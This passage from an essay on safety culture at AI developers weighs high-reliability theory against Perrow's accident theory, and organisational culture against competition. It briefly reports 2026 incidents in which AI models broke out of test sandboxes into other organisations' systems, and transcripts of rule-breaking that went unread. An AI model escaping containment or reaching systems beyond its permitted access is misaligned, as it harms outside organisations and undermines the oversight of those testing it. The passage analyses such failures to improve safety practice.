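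Dobbe draws a third position from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause harm. If the hypothetical model Heron solved every hacking task it was given, sometimes by attacking computers outside the test, it would be very reliable but dangerous. If it crashed at the start of every task, it would be unreliable but harmless. A company with careful staff and dependable software can therefore still have an accident if nobody checked how the parts would behave together.

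The two main theories are hard to test against each other, because supporters of each can explain away contrary evidence. Those who favour high-reliability theory can say that an organisation's standards had slipped before a disaster, and Perrow's supporters can say that a complex system that has run for decades without one has been lucky so far. The theories are also partly compatible, since Perrow could accept that good organisation makes accidents rarer. The remaining disagreement is over whether making accidents rare is enough, which depends on how much damage one accident would do.

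Judging by the evidence from 2026, high-reliability theory explains most of what has gone wrong at AI developers better than Perrow's theory does. Contractors left internet connections open, staff dismissed alerts, and nobody read the transcripts in which models broke the rules. A more attentive organisation could have caught these problems. Perrow's theory may become more relevant as companies connect thousands of agents to one another and to their own research systems. If a single failure in these connected systems could kill many people, a culture that only makes failures rare would not be enough.

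### Reasons to doubt that the lessons apply to AI

David Manheim, who works on AI risk, thinks safety culture is critical for AI. He argues that without it, audits and standards turn into box-ticking, as when car companies cheated on emissions tests. But in 2023 he also gave several reasons why one would be hard to build.

People in the AI industry don't agree on what the danger is, which makes it hard for them to share habits for noticing it. Everyone at an airline knows what a crash is, but at an AI developer, one engineer may worry about losing control of a model, another may worry about biased output, and a third may think both fears are exaggerated.

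People also pay more attention to a risk when they live with it or suffer from it themselves. Many of the worst AI risks are rare or lie in the future, and would mostly harm people outside the company. This is the most serious obstacle to applying the injury research to AI, because the workers in those studies were protecting themselves from injury. A tester who approves a shortened evaluation probably won't be hurt by anything the model does.

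Manheim's other main reason is that developers can't easily write a checklist for something a model has never done before. Pilots and surgeons maintain their habits with checklists and drills, which work because the same hazards recur. Manheim adds that cultures are hard to change once they have formed, and that the field took its norms from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that want to move fast.

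In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, so one kind of harm is no longer hypothetical or far away. These incidents embarrassed the companies and interrupted their work, which gives even a self-interested engineer a reason to care. They also led to something like a routine checklist, as Anthropic now asks its partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test.

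People learn from near misses mainly about accidents that resemble them. After a series of agents escape, companies can build better sandboxes without learning much about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, where the first failure might be the disaster. For dangers like that, developers have to imagine the failure in advance. Kroll and colleagues describe one method, the premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. This lets people voice doubts they would normally keep to themselves, but it misses any cause that no one on the team has thought of.

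People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Google said that its checks had worked as intended because its model stopped by itself after entering real systems. NASA could have made a similar argument about every shuttle that came back with damaged O-rings. In the injury research, groups tended to report a worse safety climate after injuries. This may mean only that they had lost faith in their managers, so it doesn't suggest that groups automatically learn from injuries.

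### Culture as a remedy

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as an operating system that engineers can install, an image they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. Culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision stands only if the airline is prepared to lose money over it.

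They illustrate the difficulty with an official critic, whom a company might appoint to argue against every launch. In experiments, a devil's advocate has little effect when the rest of the team knows the objections are part of the procedure. To be more than a formality, the critic needs information, independence, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision.

Deliberate change is still possible. DORA recommends first changing what people do and letting their beliefs follow, which fits Schein's view that assumptions form through repeated success. Kroll and colleagues give an example from teams that keep large websites running. These teams agree in advance on how much failure they will tolerate, which is called an error budget. A service with a 99.9% uptime target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, it becomes acceptable to delay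 new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can often override the rule, but they have to explain why in a review afterwards.

The error budget works because the company set the limit before anyone had a launch to defend. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts has the same advantage. But a company also has a long-term interest in keeping to its error budget, because websites that keep crashing lose customers. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, outsiders such as regulators have to impose the limit.

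### Competition as a rival explanation

Perhaps AI developers take risks mainly because their rivals do, and culture has little to do with it. Suppose two developers both want another month to test their models. Each would wait if the other did, but neither wants to lose customers by waiting alone, so both launch early. An observer who saw only the launches might conclude that both companies had a reckless culture, even though every employee may have wanted the extra month.

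Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits this explanation well, since one reason it gave was what less careful rivals would do if it paused alone. The explanation also fits the similar accidents that companies with very different reputations had within a few months of one another.

Competition is a much worse explanation for why companies under the same pressure behave differently. After the break-ins during Irregular's tests, Google took more than six weeks longer than Anthropic and Meta to tell the public. Competition also did not require OpenAI's on-call staff to let a suspicious test continue in June, since stopping one test for a day would hardly have put the company behind its competitors.

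The two explanations also overlap, because competition shapes culture over time. Christian and colleagues mention a theory that people are drawn to workplaces that suit them and stay if they fit in, so a risky workplace may gradually fill with people who like risk. A company that hires for speed and promotes whoever ships first will probably end up with staff who find caution irritating, and they may still feel that way after competition eases. Competition for staff can instead encourage caution. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI experts can choose their employer, and that some change jobs because they think a company does or doesn't take safety seriously.

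Competition probably affects the largest decisions more than culture does, such as how soon to train the next model and whether to hold back a finished one for months. Culture seems to have more effect on how a developer handles warnings once the pace is set. If so, a developer with an excellent culture could handle every alert well and still be building its models too fast, and an agreement to slow down would not by itself make anyone read the alerts.

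An agreement of that kind would also help to separate the two explanations. If all the developers slowed down together and then gave testers the time they asked for, competition was probably the main cause of the shortened tests. If some testers still had to fight for three more weeks, their companies could no longer cite competition as the reason.
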